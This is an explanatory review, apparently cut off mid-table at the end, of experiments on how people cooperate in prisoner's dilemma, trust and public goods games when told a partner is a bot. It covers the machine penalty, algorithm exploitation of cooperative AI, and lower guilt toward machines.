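# How people play cooperative and competitive network games when they know some players are autonomous agents

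## The games, the agents and what players are told

An autonomous agent, or bot, is a program that makes its own moves in a game. Researchers have matched people with such programs in economic experiments for more than five decades, and March (2019) collected 90 of these studies in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. For most of that time, researchers used the programs to hold one player's behaviour fixed while they observed the other's. More recent experiments test whether people choose a different strategy once they know that a teammate or an opponent is a machine.

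Suppose two people each play many rounds of the same game with an unseen partner. Both partners are copies of one program and cooperate in the first round, but one person has been told that the partner is human and the other that it is a bot. If the two people's second moves differ systematically over many such pairs, the label must be the reason. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind using the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known of these games.

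### Games for two players

That game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, paid their participants two cents a point on this scale (the participant's points come first, the partner's second):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
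| Participant defects | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

A player earns 30 points more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 100 instead of 70 against a cooperator, and 30 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, each gets 30, whereas each would get 70 if both cooperated. A game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect, is called a social dilemma. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) give the example of two cars meeting where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. They can pass safely if both slow down, but a driver who expects the other to slow down can push through, and if both push, both have to stop.

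These payoffs describe a game played once. In a repeated game, a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had participants play supergames, each a series of rounds against the same partner. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a supergame lasted five rounds on average. Each player earned 30 a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for good. Steady cooperation with this partner earns 5 × 30 = 150 on average, while defecting from the start earns 37 + (4 × 17) = 105. Even a selfish player may therefore cooperate in a repeated game if the partner seems likely to retaliate, whereas cooperation in a one-shot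 game needs some other motive.

Three more two-person games come up often in this research:

- In the ultimatum game one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts the split or rejects it and leaves both with nothing.
- In the trust game the first player either ends the game with a small safe payoff for both or hands the decision to the second player, who can share a larger sum or keep most of it.
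- In the dictator game one player divides a sum and the other has no say.

All of these are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests only partly overlap. In a common-interest game, players gain nothing by letting a partner down, but they still have to arrive at compatible choices. *Coordination on Networks* gives the example of a driver abroad, who does best to drive on the side the locals use. Another example is the colour coordination game that Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) study with artificial players in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*. In competitive, or zero-sum, games such as chess and poker, one side's gain is the other's loss. There is no cooperation to lose in these games, so labelling a player as a machine can matter only through what the opponent thinks of the program's skill or predictability. In a mixed-motive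 game, the label can also change how much a player minds taking advantage of the partner.

### Groups and networks

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, whatever each put in:

payoff = endowment − contribution + (multiplier × total contributions ÷ group size)

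Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, put players in groups of four, gave each player 100 tokens and multiplied the pooled contributions by 1.5. If all four contribute everything, the pool grows from 400 to 600 and each player ends with 150. If nobody contributes, each keeps 100. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the pool grows from 300 to 450 and pays 112.5 to each player, so the contributors end with 112.5 and the free rider with 212.5. Each token contributed returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the giver. This dilemma between individual and group interest exists whenever the multiplier is above one and below the group size.

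The fourth player in these groups was always a bot, and in some groups the bot never contributed. The three people in those groups could still gain by cooperating among themselves (112.5 each instead of 100), but the bot would then end up with the most.

In a network game, each player is a node, and the player's result depends only on the choices of the nodes it is linked to. A two-person game is the smallest case. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed 24 people in networks where everyone had exactly five neighbours. The payoff rule stayed the same, except that each player's "group" became the player and those five neighbours. To the players, every position looked like the same six-person game. The networks differed in whether a player's neighbours were also linked to one another, as in a closed circle of friends, or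 had mostly separate neighbours.

Many people are conditional cooperators, meaning that they cooperate to the extent that others do. If Ann gives more, her neighbour Ben may give more in response, and then so may Ben's neighbour Carla, who has no link to Ann. An agent could therefore change the behaviour of people who never interact with it. It is uncertain how far such influence spreads. Suri and Watts planted artificial players who always gave everything or nothing, and found that the generous ones influenced only their direct neighbours. Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, found that cooperation did spread from person to person, and that it spread further where players could punish one another severely at little cost to themselves. The rules of the game may therefore affect how far cooperation spreads as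 much as the shape of the network does.

Some network games also let players change who they are connected to. In one such game, from *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), a player who cooperates pays 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour receives 10 cents. A player with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 30 cents in a round. By defecting, the player keeps all of it; by cooperating, the player pays 25 cents and keeps 5. Players must treat all their neighbours alike, so they cannot reward the three who cooperate and punish the two who defect. But between rounds, some players get the chance to cut a link or form a new one after seeing the other player's last choice.

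These designs differ a good deal in what a player can see. Participants in the Suri and Watts experiments saw what each neighbour had given. Mutzner and colleagues showed participants only the group's total, so they could not tell whether the bot or a fellow human had held back. This made it hard for them to treat the bot differently.

### Three kinds of agent

The simplest agents follow a fixed rule. Mutzner and colleagues used bots that gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Tit-for-tat, the most famous rule for repeated games, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Fixed rules keep experiments clean because the researcher knows in advance how the agent will respond to anything a person does.

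Learning algorithms change their strategy as they play. The one most used with people is S++, which *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. Before play starts, S++ uses the game's payoffs to compute a set of candidate strategies and the most that each could earn. It also sets a target for the payoff per round, based on what it estimates is achievable. It discards candidates that could not reach the target, picks one of the rest, follows it for some rounds, adjusts the target based on what it earned, and chooses again. Unlike tit-for-tat, S++ does not need anyone to specify beforehand which move counts as cooperation, because it works this out from the payoffs. Crandall and colleagues tested 25 algorithms against one another, and only S++ was among the best on every measure they used. It did less well with people, cooperating about as often as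 people do among themselves, until they added ready-made messages that it could send and respond to.

Large language models are the newest kind of agent. They can hold an ordinary conversation as well as make moves, and nobody has to write a strategy for them. Anwar and Georgalos used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in their experiment. It opened with cooperation in at least nine of every ten supergames and rarely defected first. Overall, its play resembled tit-for-tat, although it punished a human's defection for longer than people do.

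Other agents copy human play. In many of the public goods experiments that March surveys, the computer replays earlier participants' contributions. In their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues likewise had their "AI" reproduce how people behave in each game, so it was no kinder and no more selfish than a human partner. In this literature, "machine" therefore refers to very different kinds of player, and a participant who reads "AI" today probably imagines something cleverer than one who read "computer" in the 1990s.

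### True identity and stated identity

A partner's true identity is whether it is a human or a machine, and its stated identity is what the participant reads about it. Disclosure means truthfully telling a participant that a player is an agent.

An experiment that compares playing with a human to playing with a disclosed bot changes both the type of partner and what participants are told about it. Participants who knew their partner was GPT-5.2, for instance, also had an unusually steady cooperator. Any difference between them and participants paired with another human could come from the label, the steadiness, or both. Experimenters can separate these effects by telling some participants the truth about their human or bot partner and giving the others a false label. Comparing two labels on the same type of partner gives the effect of the label, and comparing two types of partner under the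 same label gives the effect of conduct. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, single out the 2019 experiment for this reason.

Crossing labels with partner types requires lying to some participants, which experimental economists generally refuse to do; March's survey excludes every study that deceived its subjects. Participants may also doubt what they are told. When Mutzner and colleagues asked afterwards, 44 of 236 people said they had at some point doubted that the group was as described, although the results held without them. The design also fully separates the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour only at the start, because an agent that reacts to its partner will soon play differently if people treat it differently under each label. Bots that always give or never give avoid this problem, but they are rather unlike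 anyone a person would normally meet.

Experiments also differ in how much they tell players about who is a bot. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reviews network experiments in which people didn't know there were bots, experiments in which they knew bots were present but not which players they were, and experiments in which they could identify the bots. Shirado and Christakis included a visible-bot condition, in which participants knew which players were bots. The wording of instructions varies as well. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, everyone faced bots, but the instructions called them "Bots" for some participants and "Players" for the rest. It is therefore unclear whether the second group believed they were facing humans, which the word "human" would have settled.

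Participants may also wonder who gets the machine's money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reports that more than 160 studies differ drastically on this point and on what they told people about it. Some paid the winnings to a real person, some paid nobody, and some didn't say. In an experiment with 1,198 people, the same researchers varied this one feature. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, a summary of that work, dictators were willing to share almost twice as much with a machine when a human collected its earnings as when they had no information about who received them. Two studies with the same game and the same label may therefore not be comparable, and many reports of such experiments leave this detail out.

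### Beliefs about the partner and concern for it

Karpus and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the label might lower cooperation. People may expect a machine to cooperate less than a human would, and protect themselves against it. Or they may expect it to cooperate just as a human would, but mind less about exploiting it by defecting when they expect it to cooperate.

The payoffs in the table above show why cooperation rates alone cannot tell these reasons apart. Let *p* be the player's estimate of the probability that the partner cooperates, and let *g* be the discomfort, in points, of defecting on a cooperator. Cooperating is then worth 70*p*, and defecting is worth (100 − *g*)*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 70*p* + 30 − *gp*. The player cooperates when *gp* is greater than 30. Someone with *g* = 50 and *p* = 0.8 cooperates, because *gp* is 40. The same person would defect if *p* fell to 0.5,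 or if *p* stayed at 0.8 and *g* fell to 30, and an observer would see only the defection in either case.

Researchers can separate expectations about a partner's move from concern for the partner in several ways. They can ask participants to predict the move. They can also use the trust game, where the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, or the dictator game, since both remove those expectations and leave only concern. Repeated games are much less suitable because players also have to guess how the partner will react later, so Karpus and colleagues used only one-shot games. Yasseri and colleagues draw a similar distinction outside the laboratory. They argue that responding to what a partner does and feeling obliged to return its cooperation are separate parts of cooperating, and that people may well respond to a machine without feeling obliged to it.

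### Four views

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions about how people play when they know another player is a machine. The first is that this knowledge alone lowers cooperation, even when the machine plays well. The size of the drop is called the machine penalty. The second is that people cooperate less because they trust the machine to cooperate and feel little guilt about exploiting it. Third, Mutzner and colleagues argue that people respond mainly to what the others in their group do, and that labelling a player as a machine makes little difference when nobody can see who did what. The fourth, which draws on the economic experiments in March's survey, is that people treat a machine as a more calculating player and become more calculating and more selfish themselves.

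## The view that being told of a machine lowers cooperation

The researchers who ran the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment hold that knowing a partner is a machine lowers cooperation and keeps it low, however well the machine plays. Four of them (Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko, Jean-François Bonnefon, Jacob Crandall and Iyad Rahwan) had earlier worked together on tests of S++, the learning algorithm they used as the bot in the 2019 experiment. In the last of those tests, the interface hid who or what each participant's partner was. S++ did about as well with participants as another person would have, but the test did not show what would happen if people knew their partner was a machine.

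Doing as well as a person was not a high standard. Crandall and colleagues first paired people with S++ in four repeated games of 50 rounds or more, and both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People paired with each other also failed to cooperate consistently. When the researchers let players exchange ready-made messages, mutual cooperation doubled, both among people and between people and S++. Many participants could not tell S++ from a person. The 2019 experiment used S++ without the messages.

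### How S++ sustains cooperation

The version of S++ that Crandall and colleagues used with people chose among 13 strategies. Five each settle on a compromise between the players and keep to their side of it. Another five offer the same compromises but punish a partner who breaks them. The remaining three include one that secures the best payoff a player can guarantee and one that learns how to respond to the partner's play.

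In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. One possible compromise is steady cooperation. If the partner defects once, a punishing strategy defects in return until the partner's total, including the defection round, is lower than steady cooperation would have earned. After one round of punishment the partner has 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as two rounds of cooperation would have earned. The strategy therefore punishes for another round, which leaves the partner with 7 points instead of 9, and then returns to cooperation.

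S++ starts looking for another strategy when it earns less than its target payoff per round, which the researchers call the aspiration level. After following one strategy for *m* rounds, it updates the target:

new level = λᵐ × old level + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over those *m* rounds

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly the target moves. In the 2019 experiment, the target started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Suppose λᵐ is 0.9. If both players cooperate, the target stays at 3 and S++ keeps its strategy. If they earn only 1 point a round, the target drops to (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 1) = 2.8, and S++ starts trying other strategies. These now include some that could earn 2.8 but not 3, so S++ becomes less likely to keep pursuing mutual cooperation.

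In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) shows why an algorithm for repeated games has to account for how its partner will react. Many learning algorithms rate a strategy by what it would have earned against the moves the partner actually made. In Crandall's example, a player who meets tit-for-tat for 20 rounds earns 0.60 a round by always cooperating, or 0.24 by always defecting. But if the player always cooperates, tit-for-tat does too, and defecting against those same moves would have earned 1.00 a round. These algorithms would rate defection higher because they ignore the retaliation it would have brought.

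### The 2019 experiment

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran five sessions between December 2017 and January 2018, and each participant played at least 50 rounds with one partner. Combining the two types of partner with the two labels produced four groups:

| | Stated to be human | Stated to be a bot |
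|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 participants | 180 participants |
| Partner was S++ | 160 participants | 188 participants |

With both labels counted together, participants cooperated 46 per cent of the time with S++ and 41 per cent with a human. The difference grew during the game because cooperation with human partners declined over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with S++ stayed roughly constant. People also cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot, whatever it really was. The researchers estimated that a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points by disclosing its nature, and in their analysis of all 50 rounds the effect of the label was highly significant (p < 0.001).

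The analysis tested whether the effect of the label grew or shrank over the rounds, and found no significant change in either direction. This is the best evidence that the loss of cooperation lasts, since 50 rounds give a player many chances to discover that a partner returns cooperation. In Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*, Talal Rahwan, a senior author of the experiment, says the team had hoped participants would get past their distrust, but "people just stuck to their prejudice".

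The researchers also told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to data, people are better off treating the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those who had learned only that the partner was a bot. But the advice was a single vague sentence, and it omitted the fact a selfish player would most need to know, that the bot would return cooperation and punish prolonged defection. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest testing fuller disclosures that describe how the bot learns and how cooperative it tends to be.

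### Transparency against efficiency

From these results the researchers derive what they call a transparency–efficiency tradeoff. By transparency they mean that a bot discloses what it is, and by efficiency that it gets its partner to cooperate. Their article shows the four groups as curves over time, but a rough calculation gives averages. If the bot label costs ten points whether the partner is a human or a bot, the overall figures of 41 and 46 per cent imply the following cooperation rates:

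| | Stated to be human | Stated to be a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | about 46% | about 36% |
| Partner was S++ | about 51% | about 41% |

A bot got about five points more cooperation than a real human did when it passed as human, and about five points less when it disclosed that it was a bot. By the end of the game, the disclosed bot got as much cooperation as humans did, but only because cooperation between humans had fallen.

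Participants who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 when the partner was a bot and 0.52 when it was human. The researchers take this as a sign that people lose money when cooperation falls. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone with a cooperative partner tends both to cooperate more and to earn more.

The aspiration level of S++ also fell during the game, and it fell further when participants knew they were playing with a bot. In simulated games between two copies of S++, the aspiration level stayed much higher. People who cooperated less may therefore have made their partner less cooperative, whether it was S++ or a human. The ten points measure the label's total effect over a long game, including these reactions. A person's reluctance to cooperate in any single decision may be smaller.

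How far the tradeoff extends beyond the game is uncertain. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, a press summary of the experiment, suggests that help desk bots might give faster and more efficient help if callers took them for people. But callers seldom gain anything by betraying a help desk, so the comparison holds only if the label also makes people less willing to rely on a bot's help. The original article includes an example in which disclosure might help, because people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot when they need not worry about embarrassing it. Whether hiding a bot's nature would be acceptable is a separate question. In Nature Middle East (2019), Mittelstadt, an outside commentator, hoped people would have a right to know in most situations that they are dealing with a bot.

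### The missing effect in round 1

The article attributes the drop to a "prior bias" against bots. If people simply arrive with a prejudice, it should be visible in the first round, before the partner has done anything to confirm or dispel it. The researchers analysed the first three rounds separately, and these are the coefficients that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report, with standard errors in brackets:

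| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner stated to be human | 0.13 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.16) | 0.40 (0.16) |
| Each earlier cooperation by the partner | – | 0.98 (0.16) | 0.63 (0.12) |

A positive coefficient means more cooperation. On the usual reading of such a model, 0.47 means that a person with a 50 per cent chance of cooperating with a supposed bot in round 2 would have about a 62 per cent chance of cooperating with a supposed human. If the partner had cooperated in round 1, the same 50 per cent chance would rise to about 73 per cent, so the partner's behaviour had a larger effect than its label. The label had no significant effect in round 1, where its coefficient is smaller than its standard error.

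The experiment may have been too small to detect the effect in a single round. An estimate of 0.13 with a standard error of 0.15 is compatible with anything from about −0.16 to 0.42, and the top of that range is as high as the estimate for round 3. A significant effect in one round and a non-significant one in another do not show that the effect changed, so the prejudice may have existed from the start.

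It is also possible that the prejudice existed but did not affect the first move. In a repeated game, players may open with cooperation partly because it could lead to higher payoffs in later rounds. Even a player who cares nothing for bots may cooperate for one round to find out how this one responds.

A third possibility is that the label changes how people respond to their partner's moves. In round 2, participants cooperated less with a supposed bot whether it had just cooperated or just defected. The first case fits Karpus and colleagues' idea that people exploit machines they expect to cooperate. The second looks more like impatience, or an unwillingness to forgive a machine. The published analysis does not test whether the gap was larger in one case than in the other, so it cannot show which explanation applies. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* describes an earlier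 study by Sandoval and colleagues, which used the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game and found less cooperation with bots but no change in reciprocity. That would suggest that people start out less cooperative with a machine but respond to its moves much as they would to a person's.

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) provides better evidence of an attitude that exists before play. In its second experiment, participants learned whether their partner was a human or a bot. Before making or seeing any moves, they reported how much compassion they felt for the partner and how much they were trying to see things from its side. Those who expected a bot reported clearly less of this empathy. Calling this "prejudice" is debatable, since it may be reasonable to feel less compassion for a simple program than for a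 person.

### Replications and limits

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested one game, one algorithm and one pool of online workers. Virginia Dignum, who leads an AI ethics group at Umeå University and had no part in the study, praised it in Scientific American but wanted to see the tradeoff tested beyond that setup. It is also unclear how participants were assigned partners. The paper describes random assignment, but its reporting summary describes a rotation in which the first two people to sign up played each other and the third played a bot. A strict rotation would have given twice as many people a human partner as a bot, but the actual numbers were almost equal (350 and 348). This casts more doubt on the comparison between bots and humans than on the effect of the label.

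Another problem is that some participants may not have believed the false labels. After the game, the researchers asked participants to recall what they had read about their partner, and excluded ten people who could not, along with those people's partners. But participants could remember a label without believing it. If some did not believe the false labels, the experiment probably understates the effect.

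Harrell and Traeger's experiments come closest to a replication and are much larger than the original. In them, 4,171 adults in the United States played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed to be either a human or a bot. The partner was actually always a simple program that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Unlike S++, the first three could not become less cooperative in response to the participant.

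The bot label still lowered cooperation. It multiplied the odds of cooperating by 0.35 in the first experiment and by 0.52 in the second. A person with a 50 per cent chance of cooperating with a human would therefore have about a 26 per cent chance of cooperating with a bot in the first experiment and 34 per cent in the second. Participants also defected for the first time sooner when they believed they were playing with a bot. Harrell and Traeger afterwards asked participants how much their partner had seemed like a real person. Answers differed by about two points on a seven-point scale between the two labels, so most participants seem to have believed them.

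However, the size of the gap depended on how the partner played. When the partner always cooperated, the gap grew over the ten rounds because participants became less willing to cooperate with the supposed bot. When the partner always defected, the gap had closed by round 3 of the first experiment, and by round 7 participants were cooperating more with the bot than with the human. A fixed dislike of machines would not produce this pattern. Harrell and Traeger had not expected it, and suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may put up with behaviour from a bot that they would resent in a person.

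*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) found that people in groups cooperate less when they believe they are playing with machines. Groups of four played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with the common pool multiplied by 1.6. Every player was human, but in some groups each participant believed that the other three were machines. In the basic version, where players saw only the group's total, these participants contributed on average 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less per round (95 per cent confidence interval). This is not a fully independent test, because Bonnefon and his co-author Talal Rahwan also worked on the 2019 experiment.

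Makovi and colleagues argue that the label must account for this whole gap, because every partner was human. The label did start it, but the gap, like the ten points in the 2019 experiment, combines the label's initial effect with players' reactions to one another. All four members of such a group held the same false belief, so each saw a total that the other three had lowered, and conditional cooperators would have cut their contributions further in response.

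The drop also occurs with newer programs. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that Dvorak and colleagues (2024) found consistently less prosocial behaviour in several two-person games when people knew that the other player was GPT, OpenAI's large language model. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit, and found that cooperation depended on the opponent's type and strategy. A single figure such as ten percentage points is therefore unlikely to hold for all machines.

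People's assumptions about what "bot" means may also affect how much they cooperate. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found that participants returned a machine's kindness more when they knew a person would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. People may therefore cooperate less with bots partly because they believe no one is hurt when a bot loses, and the drop might be smaller in a study that names a human beneficiary.

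Reviewers have nonetheless treated the basic finding as established. *A new sociology of humans and machines* states without qualification that people cooperate less if they know they are interacting with bots. Experiments with different programs and several thousand participants now support that statement for two-person games, but it is too broad for groups. Makovi and colleagues also ran some groups in which participants believed that only one or two of their three partners were machines, and contributions were no different from those in groups believed to be entirely human. This comparison was exploratory, but Mutzner and colleagues also found no significant difference between labeling a single group member as human and labeling that member as AI.

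## The view that people exploit machines they expect to cooperate

The 2019 experiment showed that people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a bot, but it did not measure what they expected that partner to do. In their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues found that people expected machines to cooperate about as often as humans. They concluded that people cooperate less with machines because people are more willing to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative human, and they called this behavior "algorithm exploitation".

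They had also considered distrust as a possible cause, since people in earlier studies mistrusted forecasting algorithms even after seeing the algorithms make better predictions than their own. If exploitation was the cause instead, the gap should appear among people who expected their partner to cooperate.

### Four games played once

Karpus and colleagues recruited 1,975 people in the United States through MTurk for nine experiments. Each person played one game once, with a human or with a program that cooperated as often as earlier human participants had. In the first eight experiments, participants also predicted their partner's choice. Four of the experiments used these games:

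- **Prisoner's dilemma** (201 participants), with the payoffs of 70, 30, 100 and 0 given earlier.
- **Trust** (403 participants). The first player's safe option pays both players 30. The second player can share, for 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.
- **Chicken** (204 participants). This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but both players get nothing if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 20. It therefore pays to give way to a partner who will defect.
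- **Stag Hunt** (205 participants). Both players get 100 if both cooperate. A defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
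| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The largest gap in behaviour, 41 percentage points, was among second players in the Trust game, who already knew their partner had cooperated and so had no reason for distrust.

First players in the Trust game took a risk by cooperating, but they could not gain by betraying a partner they expected to cooperate. They trusted the AI as much as a human. Betraying a cooperator brings no gain in the Stag Hunt either, but that game also tests whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who defects on a cooperator wins by 50 points to 0 but gives up the 100 that cooperation would have earned. Few people did this, and the six-percentage-point difference between human and AI partners was not significant. However, there was a slight sign of distrust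 among players who expected cooperation, as 98 per cent cooperated with a human and 91 per cent with the AI. The researchers attribute this gap to players' lower confidence in their predictions about the AI.

In the published counts for the prisoner's dilemma, the gap arose mainly among participants who expected cooperation. Of these, 42 of 59 cooperated with a human (71 per cent) and 28 of 52 with the AI (54 per cent). Among those who expected defection, about one in six cooperated in either case (7 of 41 with a human and 8 of 49 with the AI). If participants had expected cooperation from the AI as often as from a human, but otherwise behaved the same, their cooperation rate with the AI would have risen only from 36 to about 38 per cent, compared with 49 per cent with humans.

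People may still have distrusted the AI in the prisoner's dilemma. With about 100 people in each group, the seven-point difference in expectations is compatible with anything from slightly more trust in the AI to about 20 points less. The drop in cooperation is also less certain in this game than in the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and reported p-values of 0.028 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.025 for Chicken. Two-tailed tests would put both just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result for second players in the Trust game would be significant on any ordinary test.

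### The Reciprocity game

A first player in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, because a trustworthy partner will return 70 points instead of 30. The second player may then see no kindness to repay. Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to remove this ambiguity.

The first player can stop or continue, and so can the second. If both continue, the first player then chooses whether to share four stars equally or keep all four. Each star is worth 50 cents. The second player cannot earn more by continuing than by stopping, and risks getting nothing, so continuing is purely a kindness to the first player.

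This experiment had 326 participants. At the start, 86 per cent of first players continued with a human partner and 91 per cent with the AI. Of the human second players who had the chance to be kind, 55 per cent were. At the last move, 21 of 49 first players (43 per cent) shared with a kind human, but only 11 of 51 (22 per cent) shared with a kind AI. Continuing at the start makes sense only for someone who expects kindness in return, so most people who had expected the AI to be kind went on to exploit it.

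### How much concern cooperation requires

If people lack concern for machines, trusting them more may not help. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. Let *p* be the player's estimate of the probability that the partner cooperates, and let *a* be the value the player puts on a point for the partner compared with a point of their own. A purely selfish player has *a* = 0. The two choices are then worth:

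cooperate: 3*p* + *a*[3*p* + 5(1 − *p*)]

defect: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) + *a*(1 − *p*)

In a one-shot game, cooperating is worth more only if

*a* > (1 + *p*) / (4 − *p*)

The more a player trusts the partner to cooperate, the more concern for the partner the player needs to resist defecting. At *p* = 0.5 the player needs an *a* above 0.43 to cooperate, and at *p* = 0.8 an *a* above 0.56. Someone with *a* = 0.5 would therefore cooperate with a partner who seems as likely to defect as not, but defect on one who seems reliable. This happens because a player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4, while a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and the partner gains only 3.

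Karpus and colleagues warn, based on their results, that people may find AI easier to exploit if companies and legislators announce that it will always be benevolent. In their example, a driver who is sure that an empty self-driving car will wait has less reason to let it join a line of traffic.

However, the effect of trust depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used, a player who cooperates gives up 30 points and gives the partner 70, whatever the partner does. The player needs an *a* above 0.43 to cooperate at any level of trust, so on this model expectations should make no difference. But people who expected a human to cooperate were about four times as likely to cooperate as people who expected defection. Some of this may be projection, because people who intend to cooperate may assume that others will too. But it also suggests that people care more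 about a partner who they think will treat them well. The earlier calculation allowed for this by counting only the discomfort of defecting on a cooperator.

Comparing the prisoner's dilemma with the Trust game suggests that a machine's cooperation increases this concern less than a person's does. The second player in the Trust game faces the same choice as a player in the prisoner's dilemma, whether to give up 30 points so that the partner gets 70 more, but knows that the partner has already cooperated. With human partners, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and 75 per cent of second players did in the Trust game. With the AI, the figures were 36 and 34 per cent. This comparison is only suggestive, because the games differ in other ways and had different participants, but it fits the view of Yasseri and colleagues that people may feel less obliged to return a machine's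 cooperation.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may exploit cooperative machines because they see no sacrifice to repay. A person who cooperates, even in a single anonymous game, may have been tempted to defect and given something up, whereas people may see a machine as simply doing what its designers built it to do.

### Guilt towards machines

After the Reciprocity game, first players who had exploited a kind AI reported feeling much less guilty than those who had exploited a kind human. Guilt differed more between human and AI partners than any other feeling that participants rated across the games. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) had already reported this finding in *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. The size of the effect may depend on culture. In the later comparison by Karpus and colleagues, people who exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5 in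 Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

*Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, a study of moral behaviour in shops, proposes that people see their relationship with an AI as an exchange, in which neither side owes the other anything beyond the deal. With another person, they feel bound by more generous norms, so failing to be kind feels like a breach. The paper therefore predicts that people will behave less morally towards AI because they feel less guilt.

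Dictator games give more direct evidence of weaker concern for machines. In *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) had 47 people divide 20 lottery tickets with a computer agent and with a supposed human. On average they gave 33 per cent of the tickets to the human and 15 per cent to the agent. But participants had read that nobody would receive the prize if the agent won, so giving it tickets could only reduce their own chances. In a second experiment, 184 participants each faced only one recipient, and the gap was much smaller, with 21 per cent going to the human and 15 per cent to the agent.

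De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch attribute the gap to favouritism towards one's own group, with humans as the in-group and computers as the out-group. In the second experiment, participants gave 23 per cent to recipients whose virtual face matched their own ethnicity and 13 per cent to the others, and this effect was separate from the preference for humans. Karpus and colleagues doubt that machines are simply another out-group. Previous research with the same kinds of game found that people cooperated less with out-groups because they expected less cooperation from them, but Karpus and colleagues' participants did not expect less from the AI. This is a good argument against distrust as the explanation, but favouritism could still explain why people give less to a machine in a dictator game, where the giver does not need to predict what the recipient will do.

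Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, separated guilt towards a machine from guilt towards a person who benefits from it. Each investor in their trust game had $10 and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. The trustee was a human, a robot acting alone, or a robot whose earnings went to another participant. The robots were programs that copied what human trustees had returned. Average investments were almost identical:

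| Trustee | Average investment | Link between investment and guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $6.01 | −0.54 |
| Robot with a human beneficiary | $6.18 | −0.32 |
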